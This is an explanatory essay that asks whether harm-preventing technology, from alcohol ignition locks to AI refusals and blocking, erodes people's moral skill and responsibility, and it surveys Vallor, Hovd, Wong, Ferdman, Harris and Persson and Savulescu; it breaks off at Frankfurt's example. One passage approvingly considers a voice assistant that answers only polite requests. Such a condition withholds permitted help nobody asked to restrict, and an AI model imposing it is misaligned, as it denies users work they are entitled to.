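# Does AI That Prevents Harm Erode Human Moral Skill and Responsibility?

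## What it means for a machine to prevent harm, and what people fear losing

A machine prevents harm when it makes a person's harmful choice impossible or less likely. Examples include a car that will not start for a drunk driver, a filter that deletes a threatening message, and a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison. Interest in the side effects has grown with AI, because software can now intervene in far more kinds of decisions than a lock or a gate could. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan from a group led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, lists criminal justice, welfare, hiring and finance as areas where AI already makes morally loaded decisions, and predicts that childcare and the care of relatives will follow.

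Critics say that when machines keep people from doing wrong, those people lose practice in moral judgment, lose the motive to act well, or stop feeling responsible for what they do. Defenders answer that victims' safety comes first, and some add that well-designed limits can support good conduct. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "prevention" can refer to very different machines and "erosion" to very different losses.

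### A scale of intervention

Drunk driving is a useful test case because almost nobody defends it. In the United States, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, about 30 percent of all traffic deaths (NHTSA, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, 2026). Congress has told NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require cars that detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving.

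Suppose a woman leaves a dinner over the limit and means to drive home. Engineers could give her car any of these responses, from the mildest to the strictest:

| Intervention | What the driver meets | Can she still drive off? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inform | A display shows her alcohol reading | Yes |
| Warn | The display adds that she is over the limit and could kill someone | Yes |
| Delay | The engine starts only after a wait | Yes, later |
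| Default | The screen opens on a taxi booking, which she must dismiss | Yes, after dismissing it |
| Block with override | The engine stays off unless she uses an emergency bypass | Only through the bypass |
| Block without override | The engine stays off until she passes a breath test | No |
| Block and report | The engine stays off and an authority receives the result | No, and someone learns that she tried |

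Informing and warning are forms of advising, which means giving reasons, warnings or questions while leaving every option open. The last three rows are forms of blocking, which means making the harmful option unavailable by ordinary means. If she could override the block with one tap, as people dismiss a cookie notice, the option would still be available by ordinary means and the block would amount to a warning. Delays and defaults fall in between. The taxi screen is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts behaviour without removing any of them or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. A delay barely affects her choice if it lasts a minute, but it is effectively a block if it lasts six hours.

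Real devices mix these. Volvo Cars' *Alcohol lock* describes a breath tester with a lamp that turns yellow when the driver has some alcohol in her blood but less than the legal limit. The engine will still start. If the lamp turns red, the engine won't start, and she must wait a minute before trying again. The company's *Bypass of the alcohol lock* describes an override for emergencies and for when the device is broken. The control unit logs each use of the override, and the installer sets how many times the driver can use it before the device needs a service.

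The ignition interlock, a breath-testing device that American states impose on many convicted drunk drivers, belongs at the strict end because it also records test results for the officials who supervise the offender. It can keep a car from starting, but it never cuts a running engine (Mayer 2019, *Ignition Interlocks*). If the driver fails a later test on the road, the horn may sound and the lights flash until she passes or switches off the engine. The device only warns in traffic because stopping a car in its lane can itself cause harm, as NHTSA points out in considering what future cars should do.

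Public health has had a scale of this sort since 2007, when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, first published its "intervention ladder". The *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling* sets out the rungs, which rise from monitoring a problem, through information, practical help, defaults, incentives and disincentives, to restricting and then eliminating choice. Measures on higher rungs are more intrusive and need stronger justification.

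*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) argues that the Council's ladder assumes people are most autonomous when the state leaves them alone, so that every step up must take some autonomy away. It proposes a ladder with two sides instead, because some interventions may increase a person's autonomy. The same objection applies to the drunk driver's car. Ranking machines by how much of the harmful option they leave open doesn't settle the disputed question of whether the driver loses anything of moral value as the machine gets stricter.

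### Stopping an act, withholding help, changing an intention

The car that will not start stops the woman from driving. If she instead asks a chatbot how to fool the breath tester and it refuses, it only withholds help, since she can still search the web or get a sober friend to blow into the tube. An argument that depends on the wrongdoer having no way left to do wrong therefore fits the car better than the chatbot's refusal. But if every chatbot refuses to help with a task that few people could manage alone, that comes close to stopping the act.

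Neither machine has to change what she wants. When the car won't start, she may still intend to drive and borrow another. In *Design for Socially Responsible Behavior*, Tromp, Hekkert and Verbeek (2011) classify products' influence on users by how strong and how noticeable it is. They call strong, noticeable influence coercive; weak, noticeable influence persuasive; weak, hidden influence seductive; and strong, hidden influence decisive. Their example of an obstacle to fare dodging is a ticket gate at a station. They expect it to work well on passengers who forget to buy a ticket, but doubt that it is enough for those who have no money or enjoy breaking the rule. Making the ticket double as a lottery entry might win over some of those people by giving them a selfish reason to pay.

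In their more telling example, drivers slow down for a speed bump to protect their cars, whatever they think about the children living on the street. The bump improves their driving without changing their concern for others. So a fall in the number of harmful acts, which safety agencies rightly count, is weak evidence that people's intentions have improved, as some hope, or got worse, as others fear.

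It also matters who would suffer the harm. A drunk driver on a public road endangers people who never agreed to the risk, while one alone on a closed private track endangers only herself. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that public health programmes may legitimately reduce the risks people impose on others, such as drink-driving, but should not try to coerce adults into leading healthy lives. The defenders' appeal to victims applies to the driver on the public road. A machine that locks someone out of a casino site for their own good needs a different argument, even if both machines turn out to affect their users' character in the same way.

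### Moral skill, virtue and practical wisdom

Moral skill is the learned ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it and act on that judgment. The woman at dinner needs most of this skill well before she reaches the car. She has to notice, with the second glass in front of her, that she has made no plan for getting home. She has to judge whether asking a tired friend for a lift is fair. Then she has to hand over her keys while the other guests watch.

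Critics of automation most often take their account of this ability from virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that approaches right conduct through character. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, a paper about soldiers and autonomous weapons, Vallor (2013) defines virtues as states of character, formed by habit, that reliably dispose people to excel in particular kinds of action and to live well generally. People acquire virtues through practice, as a child becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first under the guidance of someone who is already honest. An honest adult also knows whom to tell, when, how and how much. Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the developed capacity to judge well what to do in particular cases, and it directs all the separate virtues.

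A person can have moral skill without being virtuous. Aristotle required that a virtuous person know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. Someone who always takes a taxi after drinking, but only because they fear losing their licence, may know how to act well and still fall short of virtue. On Vallor's account, moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient for it. A person who sincerely wants to do right but lacks the skill will keep getting it wrong.

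### Responsibility, borne and felt

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three usual conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and a free choice. Work on human oversight of machines tends to use the first two, which require that the person caused or contributed to the outcome and understood enough of what they were doing.

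The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John caused the injury, but his ignorance seems to excuse him. The excuse weakens if his ignorance is his own fault, say because he threw away the instructions unread or missed an obvious warning sign above the button.

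Suppose the breath tester in the woman's car is faulty. It shows green, she drives, and she hits a cyclist. She caused the crash, and she may have sincerely believed she was fit to drive, but she also remembers drinking the wine. A newer version of Volvo Cars' *Alcohol lock* states that the device "is an aid and does not exempt the driver from responsibility". A manufacturer has obvious reasons to write that, but whether it is morally correct depends on how far drivers may reasonably rely on a machine meant to detect their intoxication better than they can.

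A working block also raises the question of whether people can deserve blame or praise when they had no alternative. Some philosophers hold that people are to blame for an act only if they believed they had an alternative. Others hold that people can be to blame even if they believed they had none, as long as that belief played no part in their deliberation. A similar point applies to praise. Suppose the woman calls a taxi out of concern for other people, never learning that her car had already locked itself. She could not have driven, but it seems odd to deny her credit for her decision.

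Felt responsibility, or how responsible a person reports being, is a separate concept. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured it among people supervising a simulated delivery drone while an AI system greyed out the controls it classed as unsafe. They describe a dilemma that applies to blocking in general: restricting the supervisor can make the flight safer, but it also weakens the causal link between the supervisor's actions and a crash. Questionnaire ratings can show whether people feel less responsible, but deciding whether they are less responsible requires an argument about the conditions for responsibility.

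### Three claims, and two kinds of people

The fear that harm prevention erodes people morally contains three claims: people lose skill, they lose the motive to act well, and they become or feel less responsible. Any of these could be true while the other two are false. After ten years with an alcohol lock, the woman might care about other road users as much as ever but not know when to stop drinking, because she has relied on the lock instead of her own judgment. Or she might still be able to judge her own state well but no longer bother, because she expects the lock to stop her from driving drunk. Or she might keep both her judgment and her concern, but blame the manufacturer when the lock fails and she hurts someone.

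The loss of moral skill is called moral deskilling. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on rescue workers and drone swarms, uses the term for cases where machines regularly make morally sensitive decisions in people's place, so that people gradually become less able, and less confident, to act responsibly themselves. This definition assumes that people already have the ability they lose, so the term must be widened to include young people who never acquire it.

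Deskilling is also only one possible result. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, also describes reskilling and upskilling, in which technology leads people to develop different or better moral skills. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who delegate technical work might improve their judgment and self-reflection, but concedes that there is no sure remedy if they always hand over the same narrow task first. There is little evidence about which of these outcomes occurs. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mainly of conceptual and narrative reviews. Much of that literature concerns machines that take a whole decision away from people, such as whom to shoot, whereas an alcohol lock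 removes one option and leaves the driver's other decisions to the driver.

The difference between motive and skill is easiest to see in a model that doesn't include skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators, who cooperate if their partner will. An AI that restricts what its user can do makes the user's promise to cooperate credible, so conditional cooperators cooperate in response. But the same commitment gives selfish people a material advantage, and the share of conditional cooperators falls over time. In populations that start out mixed, use of the AI eventually drops to zero. If people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can survive without this effect, although other outcomes still favour the selfish. The share of conditional cooperators falls through selection across the population, while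 each person's judgment and motives stay the same. This differs from crowding out, in which an outside control or incentive weakens a person's own motive.

Each claim also changes with the person it is about. The woman has been deciding about drinking and driving for perhaps twenty years, and she can lose that capacity. Her seventeen-year-old son may never own a car that starts after he has been drinking, so he may never acquire it. Researchers could compare her judgment with her own earlier judgment, but they would have to compare his with that of young people who grew up without the lock. If the lock breaks, she may recover old habits that he never had.

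Different arguments apply to the two cases. The Australian National University group reasons that if moral judgment develops only through practical experience, machines that remove that experience will make it harder to acquire. This applies mainly to the son. The group notes the rival view that people can learn moral judgment purely intellectually, in which case he could learn it from books and conversation. Its other argument, which applies to his mother too, is that people tend to defer to automated systems, and when a system gives verdicts without reasons, they predict its output instead of thinking the matter through as they used to. Vallor raises a related problem about supervisors. Someone fit to overrule a machine's decision must have made similar decisions, and once machines routinely make them, it is unclear where the next supervisors will get the practice.

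The same distinction applies to the other two claims. Constant control may weaken an adult's concern for others, whereas a child may learn to comply without ever forming that concern. As for responsibility, an adult who has seen how drinking affects her driving can hardly claim ignorance if she drives drunk after a lock fails. Someone who has never had to learn this has a better excuse, which may be a reason to worry about him.

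Writers disagree about which of these losses are real and how much they matter compared with the harm prevented. Vallor and others in the virtue tradition hold that moral skill comes from practice, so machines that take over the occasions for judgment put it at risk. John Harris holds that good conduct requires the freedom to choose wrongly, or, in a phrase taken from Milton, the "freedom to fall". The legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries that law may lose its moral role under technological management, which governs people by controlling what they can do instead of giving them rules they could obey or break. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson take the view that preventing grave harm can justify the loss of freedom. They imagine a "God Machine" that intervenes only when someone is about to choose a gravely immoral act. Others want machines to give advice wherever possible, so that people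 still make the judgments themselves.

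## The case that moral skill needs practice

The virtue-ethical case against machines that take moral decisions out of people's hands has four premises:

1. Virtue takes practical wisdom, because a good person has to act well in particular cases and no set of rules covers them all.
2. Practical wisdom rests on moral skills, such as noticing that someone is frightened or knowing how to refuse a friend.
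3. People acquire and keep these skills through repeated practice, with feedback on how well they did.
4. Some technologies remove the occasions for practice.

If all four are true, those technologies will cost people moral skill, and eventually virtue, unless people find practice elsewhere.

### Virtue as a skill

In book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares becoming good to learning a craft. People become builders by building, lyre players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. But practicing badly can make people worse, which is why Aristotle thinks learners need teachers.

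The philosopher Julia Annas develops the comparison in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). An expert pianist no longer thinks about each finger, but she can still adjust her playing as she goes, so it isn't a mindless routine. Annas holds that learners must understand what their teacher is doing, not just copy it, and must want to do it better. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), Wong illustrates this view of virtue with a caring nurse, who must be able to explain to an inexperienced colleague what counts as care and why. It follows that someone could do the right thing every time because a machine steered them, yet have no moral skill.

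A story told by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, shows why rules are not enough (cited in Hovd, 2023, *Tools of war and virtue*). In 2004 his sniper team was scouting Taliban routes in Afghanistan, near the Pakistani border, when a girl of five or six approached with some goats. She was acting as a lookout for the fighters, which technically made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team considered shooting her or mentioned the possibility when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that a targeting system could correctly classify people as lawful targets and still miss the reasons for sparing them.

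The most disputed premise is that this kind of judgment needs practice. The Australian National University group expects to argue that almost everyone should accept it, including people outside the virtue tradition, because judging well plausibly requires a sensitivity to what matters, and few people have that without experience. The group also says AI is too new for anyone to wait for long-term studies. It proposes a laboratory test in which people do a task where they make the moral decisions themselves, or where a machine makes some or all of them, and then get a chance to cheat. This test could detect a short-term change in honesty, but it would provide little evidence about a skill that takes years to form.

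### Mill on choosing

John Stuart Mill reached a similar view from outside the virtue tradition. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that perception, judgment and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice", and that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. People who do something because it is the custom make no choice and so get no practice. Mill grants that someone might be guided along a good path and kept "out of harm's way" without these powers, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

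Critics of harm prevention can quote all of this, but later in the chapter Mill treats restraints that protect other people differently. He says that society cannot do without them, and that the restrained person loses little, because whatever development people get from indulging themselves in ways that harm others mostly takes away from the development of those others. He even thinks that having to follow strict rules of justice improves people by developing their concern for others. He thinks restraints develop nothing of value when they apply to conduct that doesn't affect other people's good.

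Mill supports the premise that moral skill needs practice, but his argument gives little support for opposing the alcohol lock, because the lock protects other road users. However, Mill was writing about rules, which a driver has to restrain herself to obey. If the lock keeps her engine from starting, she doesn't need that restraint, so she may miss the improvement Mill expected from obeying rules.

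### Vallor's argument

Vallor adapted the concept of deskilling from the study of factory work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the Marxist writer Harry Braverman described how managers broke skilled crafts into small, repetitive tasks and moved the craft knowledge into machines and management. As Hovd reads him, Braverman was mainly concerned with power. Most workers were losing control of their work even as the total knowledge used in production grew.

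Vallor worries more about the lost skill itself than about the workers' bargaining position. She asks the reader to imagine that machines could make every beautiful and useful object people want. It would still be regrettable, she thinks, if no human could make them anymore, and losing moral skill would be far worse. She concludes that something of value would disappear even if machines made better moral decisions than people do. A defender of harm prevention can accept this and still hold that saving a life matters more.

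The analogy with factory work is imperfect, because machinists use their trade skills mostly at work, whereas people use honesty or patience almost everywhere. Automating one activity could eliminate a craft, but it would leave people many other places to practise patience.

In her 2015 paper, Vallor uses automated weapons, new media and robot caregivers as examples. She had made the case about weapons at greater length in 2013. Military planners promised that a human would stay "on the loop", able to veto a machine's decision to fire. But Vallor notes that some systems already gave the operator only a fraction of a second to do so, and that operators would probably have to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines at once. In practice they might have less discretion than air traffic controllers. She doubts that textbooks or simulators could make up for the lost experience. In the 2015 paper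 she goes further, arguing that only the actual practice of war, where mistakes have lifelong moral consequences, can give real content to words such as "courage".

The example from new media concerns attention. To comfort a distressed friend, a person has to keep listening, and Vallor worries that constant switching between screens weakens this habit. She cites a 2009 study in which Ophir, Nass and Wagner found that people who often used several media at once were worse at ignoring irrelevant information. The study is weak evidence of moral deskilling, because distractible people may be more drawn to multitasking in the first place, and filtering out shapes on a screen is a very different task from listening to a friend.

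Vallor had already written about robot caregivers in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011). Caring for someone takes knowing what they need and knowing how to provide it in a way that comforts them. Nurses build up this know-how through experience with patients. As Wong explains Vallor's argument, robots that did the job well could make the know-how seem worthless and leave people fewer chances to acquire it. But Vallor does not oppose such robots altogether. If they took over only the tasks that overburden human caregivers, the caregivers could give patients more attention.

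Vallor thinks military technology could likewise either weaken or build moral skill. Instead of a weapon that decides for soldiers, engineers could build software that points out morally important features of a battlefield or shows soldiers how well their past decisions fit norms of restraint. She says whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how they use it. She also acknowledges that academics had largely stopped discussing deskilling because computers seemed to have moved as many people into more demanding work as out of it.

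In her later work, Vallor is less confident that this will continue. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) argues that automation eventually opened up new fields for human expertise in the past, but that current technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern. Machine expertise, or something that looks like it, is becoming a convenient substitute for human judgment in many kinds of work.

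*The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor's most recent book on the subject, compares today's AI systems to mirrors because they learn from records of past human behaviour and reflect its patterns. People who let such systems judge for them risk repeating old mistakes while losing the practice they would need to do better. On her website, Vallor writes that today's most prominent AI technologies tend to reinforce unsustainable social and environmental patterns, and asks whether people could use AI to strengthen wisdom and care instead. In the abstract of a lecture she gave at the University of Oslo, she asks whether the better goal is machines that are humane towards people or machines that help people become more humane. An alcohol lock might be humane towards people without helping them become more humane.

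### From automation to blocking

A robot that nurses a patient takes over everything a human nurse would have noticed, decided and done. An alcohol lock takes over much less, and dividing moral skill into parts helps show how much. *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"*, a summary of her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*, lists attention to the morally important facts of a situation separately from the ability to deliberate and choose well. The abilities to resist temptation and to repair the damage after doing wrong also matter here.

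The lock directly removes practice in only one of these. The woman from the dinner never has to resist driving home in a car that would start. She can still notice that another guest has drunk too much and is looking for his keys. She still has to work out how to get home, and she still owes the babysitter an apology for being late. She still has occasions to pay attention to all this, so if the lock makes her careless about it, it does so by weakening her motive.

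An ignition lock that tests a driver's breath may even train one part of moral skill. Practice needs feedback, and drunk driving gives misleading feedback. Most such trips end without a crash, so a driver who gets home safely is likely to conclude that she was fit to drive. If she guesses her condition before she blows into the tube, she learns from the reading at once whether she was right. A filter that silently deletes an abusive message doesn't train the sender in this way, because he never learns that anything was wrong with it.

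Aristotle might also have seen some use in the lock, since he expected lawmakers to make citizens good by forming their habits. After the lock has kept the car from starting ten times, a driver may get used to booking a taxi. But such a habit can fall short of skill. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, distinguishes mere habits, which something in the environment triggers, from skills, which people control and can use on their own initiative. By this standard, a woman who books a taxi when the lamp turns red has a habit. She is closer to having the skill if she books it before she leaves for dinner, or when she has borrowed a car with no lock.

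How much judgment a machine takes away also depends on whether the act it prevents is sometimes right. A soldier may have to shoot in one situation and hold fire in another that looks almost the same, so a machine that makes the decision takes away a great deal of judgment. Driving drunk on a public road is almost never right, so a driver who knows she is drunk has little left to judge. A device that stops her from driving can include a bypass for the rare emergency.

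Vallor's proposal for the army seems to allow the lock. Vallor suggests that armies could automate only where human judgment is "consistently and gravely inadequate" and leads to morally intolerable errors, as long as soldiers keep plenty of opportunities to exercise moral judgment elsewhere. Alcohol impairs the judgment a driver needs to decide whether to drive, so this is a clear case of inadequate judgment, and the chance to practise is worth little.

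### Does anyone need the option of serious wrongdoing?

Most people never seriously consider murder, so it is hard to believe that they become decent by having the option and repeatedly turning it down. Aristotle says that some acts, including murder, theft and adultery, are always wrong, no matter when or how they are done. He also distinguishes a self-controlled person, who wants to do something wrong and resists, from a temperate person, who abstains gladly. Practice in resisting temptation develops self-control, which Aristotle ranks below virtue, although learners may have to pass through it to become virtuous.

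People mostly learn not to harm others in situations where the harm is small. A child grabs a toy, sees another child cry, gives it back and says sorry. The child practices noticing, choosing and making amends, and no one is badly hurt. A block on buying explosives removes none of this practice, but a school messaging system that deleted every unkind word before it arrived would remove much of it. Lost practice is therefore a stronger objection to broad blocks on minor wrongs than to narrow blocks on serious ones.

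People whose work gives them power over others' lives are an exception. An armed police officer or a doctor who may withdraw treatment has to judge when a grave act is justified. They need supervised practice in making those decisions, and small cases may not prepare them.

Vallor's side can reply that small cases may not prepare anyone else either. A man who has always been honest about small sums does not know how he will behave when he could steal a fortune unseen, and if a block has always prevented such a theft, he will find out only when the block fails. But leaving the option open would give him little practice, because such chances are rare, and if he did steal, his victims would bear the loss. Whether the freedom to do wrong has value apart from any skill it builds is a separate question.

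### Hovd: individuals or institutions?

Vallor and Sigurd Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also disagree mainly about how far moral skill carries over from one situation to another. Hovd argues that Vallor's case about soldiers works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If military courage is simply courage in a military setting, a reasonably good person who supervises weapons from far away already has most of what they need. They will have to learn new practical skills and get a clear picture of what is happening, but they won't need to develop a new character.

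He rejects the idea of a separate military virtue for two reasons. First, it would undermine civilian control of the armed forces, since most members of the US Congress, for instance, could not judge conduct that only people with combat experience can understand. Second, it is psychologically implausible, because the average modern soldier sees too little combat to build a set of virtues from nothing.

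Hovd then turns to one of Vallor's own examples, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. On 16 March 1968, as American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam, Thompson landed between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Vallor uses him to show what human moral skill can achieve even in war. Hovd agrees, but points out that much of Thompson's preparation came from civilian life. Thompson grew up in a Georgia family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal Church.

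The example makes Hovd's view plausible but does not prove it. It is one man's biography, with no comparison to the soldiers who took part in the massacre, some of whom may have had similar childhoods. Vallor can also give up the claim that only war teaches military virtue and keep most of her argument, which needs only the premise that general good character is not enough without some practice in the setting where it is needed. A kind and honest person, for example, may still be a clumsy nurse at first, because they have not yet learned how to be kind at a bedside.

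The dispute over how easily moral skill carries over matters less for blocking than it might seem. If skill carries over easily, the driver can learn what she needs in the rest of her life, and she loses little because of the lock. If it hardly carries over, she may lose the specific skill of not driving drunk, but that loss will do harm mainly when the lock is broken or missing. The lock would do more damage if skill carried over easily and deciding whether to drive after drinking were an important way to learn it, which seems unlikely.

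Hovd thinks ethical deskilling does happen, but mainly in institutions, because what counts as skill depends on a person's surroundings. For example, the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket in 1951 and again in 1964 to reduce the advantage of very tall players. Those players were as tall and as practised as before, but some of their abilities had become less useful.

Hovd argues that drones changed war in a comparable way. They made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to the pilot, so the United States could carry out many more. Obama administration officials defended the strikes by saying that the technology itself was not unlawful and that the country had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. In Hovd's view, this defense ignored scale. A single strike may be proportionate, but years of strikes leave a whole population living in fear of attack. A drone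 operator with the same character as an earlier pilot could still be unable to see this, because no single operator sees the whole campaign. Hovd therefore expects deskilling among military leaders more than among drone operators.

Hovd says that if what matters is how well the institution works, moving ethical knowledge out of people's heads and into technology and procedures is largely unproblematic. Vallor would resist this conclusion. An alcohol lock, for example, builds society's judgment about drunk driving into the car. The Australian National University group takes a middle position. It thinks a society can stay morally competent without people making every morally loaded decision, as long as it keeps enough human-run systems to preserve people's ability to make them.

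Vallor answers that institutions still need people who can judge, because good rules of engagement won't prevent disaster if no one in the chain of command can apply them with moral expertise. Similarly, someone has to decide how much alcohol should trigger a car's alcohol lock, when a driver may bypass it and what to do about false readings, and those decisions will need revising. But a few experienced people could make them, so Vallor's argument does not show that every driver needs the skill.

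### Structural causes

In other recent work, Wong also moves the problem away from individual character, but looks beyond single institutions. Wong objects that the skill model makes moral deskilling look like the result of users' bad choices, and so risks blaming them for something they can't control. Designers also have less control than people assume, because social, political and cultural conditions shape what people do with machines. Wong recommends a Confucian approach, in which people cultivate virtue through *li*, the shared rituals and courtesies that govern how they treat one another. Wong argues for bringing such rituals into people's dealings with machines.

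Restrictions on an AI can create occasions for moral practice as well as remove them. Wong cites the example of voice assistants, which some people fear make children rude by obeying whether or not the child asks nicely. An assistant that answered only polite requests would be withholding help, as a chatbot does when it refuses a dangerous question, but it would give the child more practice in courtesy than one that always obeyed.

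Ferdman gives the fullest account of how an environment can weaken people's capacities. Some skills, such as basket weaving, can disappear without much harm. But Ferdman considers any decline in core human capacities a loss, because a good life consists partly in using them. These include the capacities to reason, care about others, create things and exercise willpower. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it rarely prompts people to use these capacities and discourages them from making up for the lack. People could in theory resist by effort of will, but Ferdman thinks only "virtuous superheroes", a borrowed phrase, would manage it day after day.

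On this account, the decline can lead to further decline. People learn a capacity, and that it is worth having, from others who have it. If fewer people develop it fully, beginners will have fewer good teachers and less reason to value it, so they will settle for a shallower version. This would affect the woman's seventeen-year-old son more than her, because she grew up among people who had to decide for themselves whether they were fit to drive.

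Research on work describes a similar loss of opportunities to develop judgment. Natali (2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" to describe what happens when trainee doctors never develop judgment because AI keeps solving the difficult cases for them. Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that experts increasingly direct and check work they may not be able to do themselves, while AI appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs where people used to acquire the judgment this requires. This can happen without anyone making a bad choice. Experiments can test whether doctors, pilots and programmers measurably lose skill, but the results would not automatically apply to moral skill.

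Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. A user who asks it how to spend a free hour, settle a quarrel with a friend or choose a career may gradually stop making plans and only follow the assistant's. If a plan fails, the user can blame the assistant and learn nothing from the failure. Ferdman worries about the cumulative effect of handing over many everyday activities at once, but does not object to occasional use, or to automation that frees people from drudgery, as washing machines did. Ferdman suggests an assistant that teaches people to plan for themselves and then encourages them to stop using it.

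The structural argument becomes more serious if blocks multiply. A teenager whose car, phone, bank account and school software all prevented misconduct might rarely face a situation in which behaving well depended on them alone. An alcohol lock is far from that, and may even push the driver to plan ahead or ask a friend for help. Nobody has shown that young people live under so many blocks now, or how many it would take to do damage.

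This is probably the best version of the argument for Vallor's side, because it doesn't require any single block to do much harm. If the danger comes from the blocks' combined effect, a society can reduce it by giving young people real decisions to make elsewhere and by dropping some of the blocks. It could start with those that prevent the least harm, such as blocks on petty unkindness, and would have little reason to start with the lock on a drunk driver's car.

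## The case that good conduct needs the freedom to do wrong

The bioethicist John Harris would object to some machines that block harmful acts even if they didn't erode anyone's moral skill, because he thinks that people who cannot do wrong have lost their freedom, and with it their virtue. His argument comes from a dispute about using drugs and genetic changes to make people more moral. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that one malicious person with an engineered virus might soon be able to kill millions. They concluded that if scientists ever found safe and effective biomedical ways to make people more moral, everyone should have to use them.

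Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejected the proposal. He worries about methods that produce good behaviour by removing the option to behave badly, but he welcomes drugs and other techniques that improve thinking. He expects clearer thinking to improve conduct, as upbringing and education already do.

### Milton's phrase

The "freedom to fall" comes from *Paradise Lost* (1667), John Milton's epic about Adam and Eve. In book III, God foresees their disobedience and tells his Son that humanity will have only itself to blame, since he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris uses the line to argue that people already have what they need to do right, though he credits evolution rather than God. He also argues that even God could not have made falling impossible and still left people free.

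Harris argues that knowing what is good is different from doing it, and that a person gets from one to the other by choosing. If she cannot choose badly, then doing good is not a choice either, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He does not object to laws and moral rules, because they give people reasons not to murder but leave the choice to them.

One difficulty is that decent people seem unable to do many terrible things, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Diéguez and Véliz, in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, argue that Aristotle's virtuous person is freer for not being tempted to do wrong. They add that homicide has become much rarer in Europe over the past few centuries, partly because of better schooling, greater prosperity and political reform. It would be absurd to say that Europeans became less free as murder became a more remote option.

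Harris can reply that these people could still kill if they decided to. Their own values stop them, and they can re-examine those values. In later papers that Diéguez and Véliz quote, he says that some kinds of moral enhancement would leave room for freedom, and he objects to those that bypass a person's reasoning. This objection is narrower than the one in the Milton passage and easier to defend.

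### What Kant adds

Harris's line about virtue often reminds readers of Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, even a child who would not notice being cheated, because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant finds no moral worth in it. In his view, an act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right.

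This test is about motive, so it supports Harris less than it seems to. The shopkeeper was free to cheat, yet he earns no moral credit. The woman from the dinner passes the test if she calls a taxi out of concern for other people, even if her car has already locked itself. Kant also held that anyone who ought to do something must be able to do it, but that requires only the ability to do right. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he refuses to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law.

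Some Kantian accounts of morality pose a problem for machines that supply people's motives. Sparrow (2013) notes in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that, on these accounts, people act morally only if they act on reasons they themselves acknowledge and embrace. A drug that filled everyone with love would not meet this standard, because it would make them love things that do not deserve it.

Harris's condition that the person could have done otherwise is separate from Kant's condition that she acted for the right reason. Savulescu and Persson designed a thought experiment in which a machine removes the ability to do otherwise but usually leaves people's reasons for acting unchanged.

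### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu introduced the God Machine in a 2012 paper and described it again in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), their reply to Harris's book *How to Be Good* (2016). The machine is a computer that monitors all the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing.

It acts only to prevent gross immorality, such as murder, torture and rape. When it detects that someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and never interferes with a decision to do right. Its inventors chose this threshold because they regard interference with freedom as bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

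Under the machine, people would keep most of the freedom they have now. They could still choose careers, break promises and cheat on their taxes, and if they refrained from murder for their own reasons, the machine would not intervene. They would lose the ability to commit the gravest wrongs. The 2012 paper plays down this loss by observing that the law already denies people the freedom to commit serious crimes (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate). But people can break laws, and by 2016 Persson and Savulescu acknowledged that the machine might therefore count as a greater interference. They doubt that anyone will ever build one, but they want to know whether the disgust most people feel at the idea has a rational basis.

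### The intervener who never acts

The God Machine is a descendant of an example that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, which Diéguez and Véliz retell. It runs as follows:

1. Jones decides, for reasons of his own, to shoot Smith.
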